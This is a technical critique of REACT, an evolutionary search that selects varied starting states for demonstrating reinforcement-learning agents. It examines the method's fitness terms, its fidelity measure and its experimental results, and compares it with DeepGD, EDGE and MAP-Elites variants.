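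There is a good argument for rewarding diversity. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) selects images for testing image classifiers, where many misclassified images have the same underlying cause. It compares two sets of ten images. The classifier gets seven wrong in one set and four in the other, but the seven include several near-copies, so the set with four errors can expose more distinct faults. Two standstills in neighbouring cells probably share a cause too, so a viewer with time for ten runs doesn't need to see both.

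This argument doesn't apply to A and C. They are close in the local term only because local diversity and certainty don't measure whether the agent arrived. Discarding C as a near-copy of A would be a measurement error that no rule about duplicates can fix.

Removing true duplicates also hides how common a behaviour is. If one of ten demonstrations shows the agent standing still, the agent might freeze in a single cell or in twenty. The program could log every start it tried and how the run ended, then show the viewer a map of the failures alongside the demonstrations. On a small grid, this would take no extra simulation. In a large space, the log would still be useful, but it couldn't give a failure rate because the search doesn't choose its starts at random.

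### Weights, rescaling and exchange rates

The simplest fix is to multiply each term by a weight. Altmann and colleagues left weights out and report that preliminary studies confirmed this choice. In the example, a weight of 2.25 on local diversity would make it count as much as certainty in the distance between A and B, but the standstill would remain only 0.14 from A. Raising that distance to 0.5 would require a weight of 8.1. Two perfect walks of 3 and 17 cells would then be 1.4 apart, more than any possible difference in certainty, so the search would mostly sort runs by length.

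A tester could instead rescale each quantity by its range in the first random population, which adapts the weights to the policy without anyone having to guess them. However, rescaling magnifies quantities that hardly vary. If a well-trained agent has a certainty between 0.985 and 0.995 in every run, rescaling stretches that trivial difference to the full range from 0 to 1. In their later experiments with the robot arm, Altmann and colleagues found that local diversity and certainty contributed less to the fitness as the policy matured. This is sensible because both quantities varied less, and rescaling would undo it. The range also has to stay fixed during the search, or stored scores from different generations won't be comparable.

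Users may find it easier to state an exchange rate than a weight. Flageat and colleagues ask the user how much fitness, δ*f*, they would give up to gain an amount δ*r* of reproducibility. The program then multiplies the reproducibility by δ*f*/δ*r* and adds the result to the fitness. The multipliers for their three robot tasks were about 37, 1,000 and 6,500 because each task measured fitness and behaviour in different units, so no single default could have suited all three.

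They also tried a rule that does not add fitness and reproducibility together. A new candidate replaces the one in its archive cell if its fitness is higher by at least δ*f*, if it is at least as good in both fitness and reproducibility, or if it gains at least δ*r* in reproducibility while losing no more than δ*f* in fitness. On artificial test problems where the highest fitness came with poor reproducibility, the chosen exchange rate between the two determined whether their methods stopped short of the fitness peak or went all the way up. Methods that ignored the trade-off ended in the same place whatever the rate.

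The replacement rule can cycle, though. With δ*f* = 10 and δ*r* = 0.1, candidate B (fitness 112, reproducibility 0.5) replaces candidate A (fitness 100, reproducibility 0.9). Candidate C (fitness 105, reproducibility 0.7) replaces B, and A can then replace C. The weighted sum can't cycle because it gives every candidate a single score.

An exchange rate makes the choice explicit, but the tester still has to set it. For REACT, the tester would have to decide how many extra cells are as interesting as a drop of 0.1 in certainty. The unweighted formula already sets this rate at about eight cells, which may not be the rate a tester would choose.

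### Certainty as a behaviour descriptor

With MAP-Elites, a tester can use certainty without treating high or low values as better. The tester makes certainty and local diversity the two axes of the archive and keeps one run in each cell. Confident and hesitant runs fall into different cells, so they don't compete.

If each axis has five equal intervals, runs A and C fall into the same archive cell and B into another. MAP-Elites then needs a performance score to choose between A and C. Keeping the run with the lower return discards the successful walk, while keeping the one with the higher return discards the failure, in which the agent stands still. Narrower intervals for local diversity would separate the two runs, as would a third axis for whether the agent reached the target. The third axis is the more direct solution, but it brings the task's outcome back into the search, which REACT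 deliberately avoids.

Luck can also make an archive look more varied than it is. Flageat and colleagues point out that a solution with poor reproducibility may enter several cells, since each evaluation gives it different features. When the program measures the solutions properly, the archive shrinks to a few similar ones. In a REACT archive, one initial state might fill several cells with different real runs. A viewer could still learn from these runs, provided the display shows that they share an initial state.

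A search with certainty as a descriptor would also look for every level of certainty, including levels irrelevant to the task. Five intervals on each of two axes and two possible outcomes already give the archive 50 cells, five times as many runs as Altmann and colleagues wanted people to watch.

### Several runs from each start

The program can reduce the effect of luck directly by running the agent *n* times from the same start and averaging the scores. This shrinks the random error by a factor of √*n*, so with 32 runs the error is about 18 per cent of what it is with one.

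Evaluating each candidate repeatedly leaves far fewer evaluations for new candidates. Flageat and Cully propose comparing methods under a fixed number of evaluations per generation, so that a method can't gain an advantage by running more tests. Flageat and colleagues set this number at 16,384. Ordinary MAP-Elites can try that many new candidates in a generation, but a method that evaluates each one 32 times can try only 512.

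Running each candidate 32 times would take little computation on REACT's grid, about 17,000 short runs in total. The robot arm has a larger population and a longer search, which mean about 38,000 runs of 50 steps each if the crossover and mutation rates are the same as on the grid. Repeating each of those runs 32 times would take about 61 million steps, twelve times as many as Altmann and colleagues used for the policy they trained longest.

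Archive-Sampling, which Flageat and Cully introduced, needs less computation. It gives each new candidate few evaluations and re-evaluates the whole archive once per generation, so candidates that scored well by luck gradually lose their advantage. In the experiments by Flageat and colleagues, re-evaluating the archive took 2,048 of the 16,384 evaluations. For the robot arm in REACT, rerunning all 30 members of the set in each generation would increase the number of runs by roughly 80 per cent.

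On simple artificial problems, the methods with 32 evaluations per candidate found slightly more reproducible solutions than those with fewer, because fewer evaluations leave larger errors. But they did poorly on Ant, a task with a simulated four-legged robot. Flageat and colleagues suspect that controllers that walk reliably there lie among ones that often fall, so a search that rejects every unreliable candidate never reaches the reliable ones. The methods with fewer evaluations kept some unreliable candidates long enough to produce better ones. Something similar could happen in REACT if an unusual but unrepeatable run comes from a start close to one where the agent always fails.

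Accounting for the trade-off between fitness and reproducibility improved the final archives most clearly for Walker, a two-legged robot, with *p* < 0.005 over ten repetitions. For Hexapod, which has six legs, most of the new methods reached only *p* < 0.1, short of the usual 0.05 threshold. These searches evolved robot controllers, and for Ant and Walker the randomness came from the starting positions and speeds of the joints. REACT instead searches over the starting state, so the results support repeating runs in general but don't show how many runs a search like REACT needs.

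If the program runs the agent several times from the same start, it also has to choose which run to show. It could choose the run with the smallest average distance to the others and label it with the share of runs that ended the same way. The average distance among all the runs would also show how much the agent's behaviour varies from that start. Action probabilities indicate this only indirectly, since the agent may be undecided between two moves that lead to the same path.

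### Separate objectives

A search can also treat the fitness terms as separate objectives. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Pareto selection favours candidates that no other candidate dominates, which together form the Pareto front, so the tester doesn't have to choose relative weights for the objectives in advance.

If the objectives are high local diversity and high certainty, A and B both survive because neither dominates the other. The search discards the standstill, C, because A is equally certain and visits more cells. If the objectives are high local diversity and low certainty, B dominates both A and C, so the search discards the standstill again. Adding population diversity as a third objective could save the standstill, but only if it is in the right place.

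Villin, Masuyama and Nojima (2021), in *Effects of Different Optimization Formulations in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, compared adding scores together with Pareto selection for training agents to play in different styles. In the Atari game Boxing, they measured aggressiveness by how quickly a match ended and defensiveness by the average distance from the opponent. They rescaled both scores before adding them so that they would count equally.

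The sum still produced little variety. Most of its populations gathered around a defensive style, which an agent can learn just by running away. Averaged over six experiments, the highest aggressiveness in a population was 0.29 with the sum and 0.87 with Pareto selection, while the highest defensiveness was 0.53 with the sum and 0.73 with Pareto selection. In Tennis, the sum favoured moving back and forth over aiming well, which is harder to learn. Rescaling puts two objectives in the same units but doesn't make them equally easy to achieve. A REACT-style search that added up its terms could have the same problem if long runs were easy to find and uncertain ones were rare.

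Adding an objective hurt results in Boxing but improved them in Tennis. When Villin and colleagues added winning as a third objective in Boxing, the share of agents that won more than 95 per cent of their matches fell from 81 to 51 per cent. They suggest that winning largely duplicated aggressiveness and made the Pareto front larger, which weakened selection. In Tennis, where moving around a lot tended to hurt performance, adding winning as an objective raised the share of agents that won over half their rallies from 24 to 40 per cent. So a tester should check whether a new objective overlaps with the existing ones before adding it.

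A crowded Pareto front is a bigger problem when the population is small. On the grid, REACT chooses ten survivors from about 23 candidates in each generation. If its three fitness terms were unrelated, about eight of the 23 would be undominated on average. Pareto selection would fill most of the places with those eight without ranking them by usefulness, and the program would need another rule to fill the rest.

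Flageat and colleagues apply the idea within an archive, where each cell keeps a front of solutions with different balances of fitness and reproducibility. The user can then choose after seeing the available solutions. This method produced better final archives than their two methods that used 32 evaluations and a preset exchange rate. The improvement was clear for Walker and less certain for the other tasks. The drawback is that the collection is larger and the user still has to choose from it.

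### Scoring whole sets

The methods so far score one run at a time, but the viewer sees a set. In DeepGD, each candidate in the genetic algorithm is a complete set of test images, and two objectives apply to the set as a whole. One is the classifier's average uncertainty. For a single image, this is

1 − Σ *p*²

where the sum covers the probabilities *p* of all classes. With four classes, it is 0.06 if the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and 0.75 if they are all equal.

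The other objective is geometric diversity. A separate neural network turns each image into a vector of features, and the program computes the squared volume that these vectors span. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles give 1, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) give 0.36, and two identical vectors give 0. A single exact duplicate therefore reduces the diversity of an entire set to 0. The order of the images does not affect the result.

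Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested DeepGD on six combinations of image collections and classifiers. They estimated the number of faults by grouping similar misclassified images, then divided the number of faults each test set revealed by the most that a set of its size could reveal. Averaging their six results for each method gives the following for sets of 100 images:

| Method of choosing the images | Share of possible faults found |
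|---|---|
| Random | 12% |
| Highest uncertainty by the formula above | 42% |
| Lowest probability for the chosen class | 44% |
| Uncertainty and diversity together (DeepGD) | 47% |

Uncertainty accounts for most of the gain, and diversity adds a few points. Even that small addition may be overstated, because the same network supplies the features used to score diversity and to group errors into faults. A search that spreads its images over those features has an advantage when the same features are used to tell faults apart. The comparison also did not include a search for diversity alone.

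The result doesn't transfer directly to agents. Earlier studies found a medium to strong correlation between a classifier's uncertainty and its errors, but a classifier makes only one decision about an image, and the image has a correct label. An agent makes many decisions in a run, several moves may be equally good, and the agent can be completely confident while standing still. Its uncertainty is therefore likely to predict its failures less well, which would make diversity more important for finding them.

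DeepGD also shows that separate objectives only postpone the choice of scale. The search produces a front of possible sets, and the program selects the set closest to an ideal point, which combines the highest uncertainty and the highest diversity found on the front. Aghababaeyan and colleagues give this distance without rescaling. They report diversity scores of 13.20 and 18.28 for two example sets of four images, a gap of about 5, whereas average uncertainty with ten classes can't exceed 0.9. If the program uses such values directly, diversity almost entirely determines the final choice, much as certainty dominates the distance between A and B.

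Scoring whole sets would have other advantages for REACT. DeepGD can evolve 700 sets over 300 generations because the classifier processes each image only once. A tester could similarly record a pool of runs first and then search for the best ten. On the grid, with an agent that always takes its most probable action, 81 runs would cover every start, and comparing sets would need no further simulation. All runs would also be compared under the same conditions, regardless of when they were recorded. In a continuous task, the pool would have to come from random starts or a preliminary search, and the selected set could not include any behaviour missing from the pool.

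## How a set of demonstrations is judged

A rising fitness curve shows only that the optimiser works, because a search that keeps its highest scorers will raise its score whatever that score rewards. If REACT's fitness rewarded starts in even-numbered rows, it would climb and level off in much the same way, but a viewer would learn nothing more about the agent from the demonstrations. To find out whether a set of demonstrations is informative, a tester needs a measure that the search did not optimise.

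### Returns and lengths

In their first preprint, of April 2024, Altmann and colleagues judge a set of demonstrations by the return and length of each run. They draw one box plot for the returns and one for the lengths, in which the box spans the middle half of the values and the whiskers reach towards the extremes. They read a wide range between the whiskers as greater diversity and a large box as a sign that the runs are evenly spread. But a large box can also occur when the runs cluster at two distant values. If five runs return 40 and the other five return −100, the box stretches from −100 to 40, although no run lies in between.

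Neither quantity appears in the fitness function, but length is closely related to it. Once the program has removed consecutive duplicates, the length of a run in which the agent never returns to a cell is almost exactly the number of cells that local diversity counts. Searching for runs with different local diversity will therefore also produce runs of different lengths.

Return is the better check. It too depends partly on length, but it also reflects whether the agent reached the target, which the fitness function does not measure. The agent that moves back and forth between two cells gets a return of −100, and the one that steps directly onto the target gets 49, although both have the same local diversity.

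### Fidelity as the spread of returns

The later REACT papers condense the returns into a single number, which they call fidelity. It is a length-weighted measure of how far the returns of the shown runs depart from their average. For *n* runs of equal length, the evident intention is

fidelity = (1 / *n*) Σ | *R*(τ) − *R̄* |

where *R*(τ) is the return of a run and *R̄* is the average return of the set. A higher value counts as better. In plain words, fidelity is the spread of the returns.

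Leaving the length weights aside, ten runs on the grid might score as follows.

| Returns of the ten runs | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| All 40 | 0 |
| Nine at 40, one at −100 | 25 |
| Evenly spaced from −100 to 40 | 39 |
| Five at 40, five at −100 | 70 |

A set with only two outcomes, each repeated five times, gets the highest fidelity score. REACT avoids this weakness in population diversity by measuring the distance to the nearest neighbour instead of the average distance, but fidelity reintroduces it at the evaluation stage.

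A perfect policy can score above zero, too. If it starts once beside the target and once 16 steps away, its returns are 49 and 34, so the fidelity is 7.5 even though the demonstrations reveal no flaw. But the four perfect walks from the corners of the nine by nine grid all have the same return and score 0, although Altmann and colleagues argue that such a set helps a viewer. Subtracting each return from the best possible return from the same start would remove the effect of distance. This is easy on the open grid, where the best possible return is 50 minus the number of steps on the shortest path.

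Fidelity also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward in a task by ten would make fidelity ten times higher without changing the agent's behaviour, so scores from different tasks are not comparable. Percentage increases avoid the problem of units, but they depend on the baseline. Altmann and colleagues report "up to 400% increased fidelities" in the abstract of their 2024 conference paper. A 400% increase means that the returns are five times as spread out as the baseline's, not that a viewer understands the agent five times as well. If the baseline set has a spread of two points, a spread of ten points is enough to achieve it.

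### Where the measure came from

REACT adapts its fidelity measure from one that Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) designed for a different kind of explanation in *EDGE*. EDGE identifies the time steps in a run that mattered most for the final reward. It collects many runs, trains a second model to predict the final reward from the states and actions, and ranks the steps using that model's weights. It needs no access to the agent's network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups EDGE with other methods that look for the important elements of a run, including HXP, which searches for the actions that contributed most to a chosen outcome, such as success or failure.

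An explanation of this kind can be false. The second model might predict rewards well and still highlight steps that had no influence on the result. To test it, Guo and colleagues take the highlighted steps and find the longest unbroken sequence among them. They replay the recorded actions up to the start of that sequence, replace the actions within it with random ones, and then let the agent finish the game. The score is

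log(*p*l) − log(*p*d)

where *p*l is the length of the sequence as a share of the whole run, and *p*d is the change in final reward as a share of the largest change possible in the game. A low score means high fidelity, because a short disturbance had a large effect.

For example, suppose EDGE highlights ten consecutive steps in a run of 200, so *p*l is 0.05. If random actions during those steps change the reward by the maximum amount, the score is −3.0 (using natural logarithms). If they change it by only a quarter of the maximum, the score is −1.6. Guo and colleagues tested three games, Pong and two contests between simulated humanoids, and EDGE had the best fidelity in all of them. They acknowledge that the test could be improved, for instance by considering several separate sequences instead of only the longest.

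REACT's version keeps the difference in reward and the length, but drops the experiment that connected them, which changed the agent's actions to see what happened. It instead compares the returns of runs that began in different places, and those returns can differ simply because one start was further from the target. The measure also has no explanation to disprove, since a run records only what the agent did, not why. "Explanatory power" fairly describes EDGE's measure, which checks whether the highlighted steps influenced the result, but "spread of returns" is a more accurate name for REACT's.

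"Fidelity" has at least one other meaning in this field. Some methods train a simple, readable policy to stand in for a neural network, and *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "fidelity" for how closely the simple policy reproduces the original agent's choices. Its training objective includes the squared difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to an action. A high fidelity score in a paper on explainable reinforcement learning may therefore refer to imitation, influence or spread.

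Guo and colleagues also judged their explanations by how useful they were. They collected 2,000 games the agent had won, found the 30 time steps that were most often important, and forced the agent to act at random at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points when they chose the steps with their own method, EDGE, and by 20 to 30 points when they used four rival methods. In the two humanoid games, the best rival came within about two points of EDGE, which is less than the variation between repetitions, so EDGE's advantage there is doubtful.

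A similar test would suit REACT. Altmann and colleagues suggest that the starts it finds could be used to train the agent further, but they don't try this. A tester could retrain one copy of the agent on the evolved starts and another on random starts, then compare how often each still fails. Without requiring a definition of variety, this would show whether the search had found useful weak points.

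### What the printed formula computes

The formula printed in the REACT paper subtracts the absolute value of the average return and takes that average over steps instead of runs, so it does not measure spread.

In the first case, a set contains two identical runs of 10 steps, each with a return of −50. The returns have no spread, so the score should be 0. Their total is −100 over 20 steps, which makes the absolute average 5. Each return is 55 away from 5, so the score is 55. If the absolute average is taken over runs instead of steps, it is 50, and each return is 100 away from it. The score is 0 only if the average is signed and taken over runs, which makes it −50.

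The second case is the training run on the grid, which takes 16 steps and returns 34. A single run has no spread either, which matches the reported fidelity of 0. But the printed formula gives about 32, the difference between 34 and 34/16.

| Average that the formula subtracts | Two identical failures | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, per step (as printed) | 55 | 32 |
| Absolute, per run | 100 | 0 |
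| Signed, per run | 0 | 0 |

The reported zero therefore suggests that the program didn't follow the paper's description, at least for that figure. We can't tell from the zero which of the other two versions the program used, because both give the same result whenever the average return is positive.

This hardly matters on the grid, where most runs reach the target and the average of a set is therefore usually positive. It matters a great deal for the robot arm, where the agent loses a point for every step away from the target and can never score above 0. For example, a set of two 50-step runs that both return −2 has no spread, while a set of two that return 0 and −4 has a spread of 2. Yet both sets score 4 with an absolute average per run, and both score 2.04 with the printed formula. When every return is zero or negative, either absolute version measures how large the penalties are on average,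 so a set of uniformly slow movements would score higher than a varied set of quick ones.

Altmann and colleagues published the journal version in SN Computer Science in April 2026. Its abstract still lists fidelity among the measures but gives no formula. It is unclear which version produced the reported numbers, so the fidelity scores for the robot arm are hard to interpret.

According to the same abstract, Altmann and colleagues also ran a search that optimised fidelity directly, and found it more effective for mature policies in continuous control. Because that search optimised fidelity, fidelity is not an independent measure of its results. If "more effective" means that its sets had higher fidelity, any working optimiser would be expected to achieve that, and a third measure would be needed to show that those sets were more informative.

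### The interquartile mean and the optimality gap

Because the search begins with random starts, it produces a different set each time. Altmann and colleagues therefore repeat it and summarise the fidelity scores by their interquartile mean, which is the average after discarding the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores. Suppose eight searches score 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20 and 95. The ordinary mean is 25, which is higher than seven of the eight scores. The interquartile mean is the average of 14, 15, 16 and 18, or 15.75, which is much closer to what a typical search achieves.

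The interquartile mean is sensible when each score represents a whole search. It should not be applied to the runs within one set, because the extreme runs are often the ones a viewer most needs to see. If nine of ten demonstrations return 40 and one returns −100, the interquartile mean is 40, which hides the failure. Even across searches, it hides the occasional search that finds a rare failure the others missed, so a tester who cares about rare failures should also look at the individual scores.

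The second summary, the optimality gap, measures how far an agent's returns fall short of a reference score on average. Developers normally want it to be small, but Altmann and colleagues count a larger gap as evidence of a more varied set. This makes some sense for an agent that usually succeeds. If random starts produce near-perfect runs, a set with a larger gap must contain some worse ones, and these may show the viewer something new.

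However, the gap fails as a measure of variety in simple cases because it depends only on the average return. With a reference score of 50, five runs at 40 and five at −100 give a gap of 80, and so does a set whose returns are evenly spaced between those values. Ten identical failures at −100 have no variety, yet their gap is 150, the largest possible on this grid. A large gap combined with a low spread would identify such a set, so the two numbers are more useful together than either is alone. The gap also grows when the starts are further away, unless the reference is the best return possible from each start.

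### Whether people understand the agent better

All these measures describe the runs, but the demonstrations are meant to help a person understand the agent. Altmann and colleagues argue that ten varied runs would let somebody assess a trained policy properly, but they did not test this on anyone. In their conclusion, they call such a study "inherently task-specific and therefore out-of-scope".

A study on the grid alone would have supported a claim about the grid, even though people who learn to judge an agent there may not be able to judge a robot arm. The computed measures are also task-specific, and the researchers still reported them for each task.

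Cost is a stronger reason to evaluate policies without human participants. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) do this because human studies of interpretability are expensive and because researchers have no agreed definition of interpretability, so any claim depends on the definition chosen. Their approach is a reasonable way to compare many policies cheaply, but it can't show that the chosen definition matches what people understand.

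Two earlier methods of summarising agents were tested with human participants. The first, HIGHLIGHTS (Amir and Amir, 2018), picks out the states where the choice of action matters most to the expected return. If the agent expects returns of 40, 39, 38 and −60 from its four moves, the best and worst differ by 100, so the state is a good candidate. If it expects 40, 39, 39 and 38, they differ by only 2. HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own estimates, so it can miss a dangerous state that the agent has misjudged, such as one in a part of the grid it hardly visited in training.

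In Amir and Amir's user study, participants watched short summaries of agents playing Pac-Man and judged how capable the agents were. They did better with a version of HIGHLIGHTS that also avoids showing similar states than with simple baselines. This supports the general idea that variety helps a viewer, but it supports REACT only indirectly, because the summaries came from ordinary games rather than games started from initial states that a search had picked for being unusual.

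The other method, from Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), selects what they call interestingness elements. As Altmann and colleagues describe them, these include how often a situation occurs, how certain the agent is of its action, and how much the value of its situation changes. The program chooses sequences that are far apart and joins them into a video. Sequeira and Gervasio concluded from a user study that people need to see several kinds of element to recognise both what an agent can do and where it fails. REACT uses certainty and distance but has no counterpart to frequency.

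A later extension, *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022), could help to fill that gap. It groups an agent's recorded runs into clusters using only the interestingness data. A tester could cluster many random runs this way and count how many of the clusters a set of ten demonstrations covers. This would check REACT against a description of behaviour that shares only certainty with its fitness function. The size of each cluster would also show the viewer roughly how common that behaviour is.

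Guo and colleagues also ran a user study for EDGE. They report that EDGE was better than methods that explain single actions at helping participants identify good policies and work out why a policy had failed. Participants saw important moments within a run, so the study gives no direct evidence about which runs to show.

Some researchers replace the person with a model of one. Altmann and colleagues cite work by Lage and colleagues, who chose state-action pairs for a summary by testing how well an imitation learner could predict the agent's actions in all the states left out. An imitation learner copies behaviour from examples without using rewards or goals. Lage and colleagues also tried a learner that infers the agent's goal. Summaries built for the imitation learner proved more helpful when the domain was unfamiliar. REACT could be tested in the same way with little effort. An imitation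 learner could be trained on the ten evolved demonstrations and scored on how often it predicts the agent's moves in the remaining cells, and the test could then be repeated with ten random runs. If the evolved set led to no better predictions, it would be harder to believe that it taught people more.

A study with people would need to test how well they judge the agent, not only whether they like the demonstrations, because somebody can find a video convincing and still misjudge the agent. One group could watch a set from REACT and another could watch ten random runs. Both groups could then look at new starting cells and predict whether the agent will reach the target from each. In the robot-arm task, which Altmann and colleagues present as a case where REACT could help to choose between policies, participants could say which of two policies they would deploy.

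The researchers should also ask viewers to estimate how often the agent fails, since a varied set may make these estimates worse. Suppose the agent fails from 4 of the 81 cells, or about 5 per cent. A random sample of ten cells has a 58 per cent chance of including no failures, and people who see such a sample would probably conclude that the agent never fails. If REACT includes two of the failures in its ten demonstrations, viewers learn that the agent can fail and perhaps where. But unless somebody tells them how the demonstrations were chosen, they may well estimate the failure rate at 20 per cent.

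## What the experiments on the joint fitness found

Altmann and colleagues tested the joint fitness on five trained policies, two for grid tasks and three for the robot arm. They judged the results mainly by fidelity, which is roughly the spread of the returns. REACT's demonstrations scored higher than runs from random starts for three of the policies and slightly lower for the other two, the better-trained arm policies. Searching for population diversity alone did about as well overall as using the complete joint fitness. The comparison with random starts favored REACT, because its search could choose from about 53 times as many runs.

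### The policies and the baselines

The first policy crosses the open 11 by 11 grid. Altmann and colleagues trained it for 35,000 steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The second policy crosses a grid of the same size with holes in the floor, where falling into a hole ends the run with a reward of −50. After 150,000 steps of PPO, it had only just begun to succeed, reaching the target from its training start in 14 steps for a return of 36.

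For the grids, Altmann and colleagues ran the search ten times with different random seeds and averaged the results. All ten runs tested the same trained policy, so the averages show how dependable the search is on that policy. Another policy from the same training procedure might have different faults and produce different scores.

The three arm policies were trained with soft actor-critic for 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 steps. The least-trained policy reaches the target only some of the time, the next does so reliably but imprecisely, and the last succeeds from a wide range of positions. During training, the gripper always started at the centre of the workspace, and the simulator placed the target at random in a surrounding cube with sides of 0.5. For the tests, Altmann and colleagues instead fixed the target at the centre and searched over the gripper's starting position. They encoded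 each of the three coordinates in nine bits, which gives about 134 million possible starts. As on the grids, the search used a population of 10 and ran for 40 generations.

The experiments compared REACT with three baselines. The first is the random initial population, before any evolution. The second uses the same evolutionary algorithm with fidelity as the fitness. The third is the single start used in training, which scores zero for every policy because a single return has no spread. For the arm, the training start doesn't test the task, because the gripper begins at the centre, where the tests also put the target.

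### Final scores

The table gives the final fidelity of each set, with the reported variation.

| Policy | REACT | Search for fidelity | Random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, 35,000 steps | 0.744 ± 0.147 | 0.255 ± 0.010 | 0.355 ± 0.120 |
| Grid with holes, 150,000 steps | 2.130 ± 0.324 | 0.291 ± 0.023 | 1.486 ± 0.250 |
| Robot arm, 50,000 steps | 0.842 ± 0.127 | 0.336 ± 0.010 | 0.106 ± 0.025 |
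| Robot arm, 100,000 steps | 1.373 ± 0.212 | 2.487 ± 0.132 | 1.681 ± 0.392 |
| Robot arm, 150,000 steps | 0.137 ± 0.022 | 0.249 ± 0.012 | 0.173 ± 0.030 |

REACT scored about twice as high as random starts on the open grid, 43 per cent higher on the grid with holes, and eight times as high for the least-trained arm policy. It scored 18 and 21 per cent lower for the other two arm policies, but the ranges overlap, so the search may have made no difference there. None of these figures matches the "up to 400%" in Altmann and colleagues' 2024 conference abstract, which predates this table.

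REACT raised the plain spread of returns, meaning their average distance from the mean, by 43 per cent, but a gain of that size can come from a small change in what the viewer sees. On the grid with holes, a successful run returns about 40, and a run that ends in a hole soon after the start returns a little under −50. The spread across ten runs is therefore 16 points if one ends in a hole and 29 if two do, an increase of 78 per cent.

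The scores are only comparable within a row, and their scale is puzzling. If the 16-step training run on the open grid is a shortest path, the start and the target are in opposite corners. A flawless agent starting from random cells would then get returns that differ from their average by about 3 points, because some cells are further from the target. Yet random starts scored only 0.355, even with an agent that sometimes fails outright, so the program must have rescaled the values. The scale of the arm's returns is also puzzling. With a penalty of 1 for each of 50 steps, every return should be between −50 and 0, but the plot of training returns has an axis from −100 to 40. The experiments may have used a different reward from the one described.

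Geometry probably accounts for part of REACT's gain on the open grid. Altmann and colleagues report that the evolved runs visited the outer cells more often than the random ones did. If a flawless agent started only from cells along the edge, its returns would be 4 points from their average instead of 3, a rise of 35 per cent unrelated to the quality of the policy. REACT's gain was 110 per cent, so geometry is unlikely to explain all of it. Correcting the returns for distance would show how much of the gain has another cause.

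The curve for the grid with holes also shows that the joint fitness and fidelity can move in opposite directions. For about ten generations, fidelity fell below the level of the random starts while the joint fitness rose. Fidelity then climbed to its final value of just over 2. Altmann and colleagues note that population diversity made up most of the fitness before fidelity began to rise, and that local diversity and certainty mattered more afterward. They take this as a sign that the local terms refined the selection. The timing is consistent with that, but a curve from one kind of search can't rule out that fidelity would have recovered without those terms.

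### What each term contributes

Altmann and colleagues ran ablations, which are experiments that remove parts of a method to see what they contribute. They repeated the search with population diversity, local diversity or certainty as the only fitness, and once more with a simple sum of the three.

Population diversity alone scored slightly higher than the joint fitness on the open grid and slightly lower on the grid with holes. For the arm policy with 50,000 steps, it scored higher than the joint fitness and every other ablation. With 100,000 steps, the joint fitness scored clearly higher than each term alone, but no higher than random starts. With 150,000 steps, all the ablations scored about the same. The joint fitness therefore beat both random starts and population diversity alone only on the grid with holes, where its lead over population diversity was small.

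Altmann and colleagues suggest that the open grid is too simple for the other terms to help, and that the least-trained arm policy responds too little to fine local differences. The holes may make the local terms more useful. An agent that starts beside a hole may fall in after two steps, while one that starts in the next cell walks all the way to the target. The two runs can be close together in space, but one visits 3 cells and the other perhaps 13, so the local term adds 0.12 even if the certainties are equal. This would help the search keep both runs. The explanation is unconfirmed, because nobody has checked which runs the local term helped to keep.

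The optimality gap, the average shortfall from a reference score, gives the same ranking on the grids. Population diversity alone had the largest gap on the open grid, followed by the joint fitness, which had the largest gap on the grid with holes. This agreement adds little support because both measures are calculated from the same returns.

These ablations also leave out the most informative test of certainty, which would remove only that term and keep the other two. Testing each term alone shows whether it can guide a search unaided, but not whether it improves the joint fitness. Local diversity needs the same test. If population diversity and local diversity together performed as well as the complete formula, a tester could drop certainty and use the method on policies that have no action probabilities.

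### Searches that fill up with copies

Searches that used only local diversity or only certainty scored close to zero on both grids. This may be because of how the searches were designed, rather than because neither quantity is useful. The joint fitness rewards a run for differing from the other runs in local diversity or certainty, but the ablations used the raw values, so a copy of a run had the same fitness as the original.

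On the open grid, searching for the highest local diversity favors the run that visits the most cells. Unless the agent wanders from some other start, this is the walk from the far corner, which is probably the training start. Mutation and crossover then produce more starts in or near that corner, which score almost as well, so the search can end with ten nearly identical walks and a fidelity near zero. Altmann and colleagues found that this search did produce demonstrations similar to the one from the training start.

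The ablation removes both the other quantities and the comparison with the rest of the set. A fairer test of local diversity or certainty would keep that comparison by rewarding distance in the tested quantity from the nearest run in the set, as the joint fitness does.

The search for certainty may also have run in the wrong direction. Altmann and colleagues define its fitness by the equation for certainty, and the algorithm keeps the candidates with the highest fitness. If the program followed that equation, the search rewarded confident runs, which is the opposite of what Altmann and colleagues said they wanted in 2024, when they expected runs with low certainty to reveal failures. In that case, the failure of this ablation would not be evidence against searching for uncertainty.

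The simple sum would have the same bias, because it adds certainty to the two diversity measures. Suppose a copy of a confident walk has a certainty of 0.95, a local diversity of 0.20 and a population diversity of zero, for a total of 1.15. A hesitant run from another part of the grid, with a certainty of 0.60, a local diversity of 0.10 and a population diversity of 0.30, scores only 1.00. The search would keep the copy and discard the new behaviour. On both grids the sum scored below the joint fitness, as this example would suggest.

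Reversing the sign alone would not fix the certainty search. A search for the lowest certainty would fill up with copies of the least certain run, and its fidelity would probably also be near zero. Adding 1 − *C*(τ) to population diversity and comparing the result with population diversity alone would test whether uncertainty is worth seeking. The researchers don't report such a test, so the question remains open.

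### Why a search for fidelity can lower it

The search that used fidelity as its fitness ended with a lower score than random starts on both grids, even though its first population was made up of random starts. The score fell from about 0.36 to 0.26 on the open grid and from about 1.5 to 0.3 on the grid with holes. Altmann and colleagues conclude that diversity and uncertainty are better targets than fidelity, and suggest that the fidelity search did poorly because it ignored diversity.

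The low scores are evidence of a flaw in the fidelity search, and they don't show that fidelity is a bad target. REACT found a set with a fidelity of 0.744 on the open grid, so high-fidelity sets existed and the fidelity search missed them. A working optimiser can't reach a lower fidelity than a search that ignores fidelity, at least on a grid small enough to try every start.

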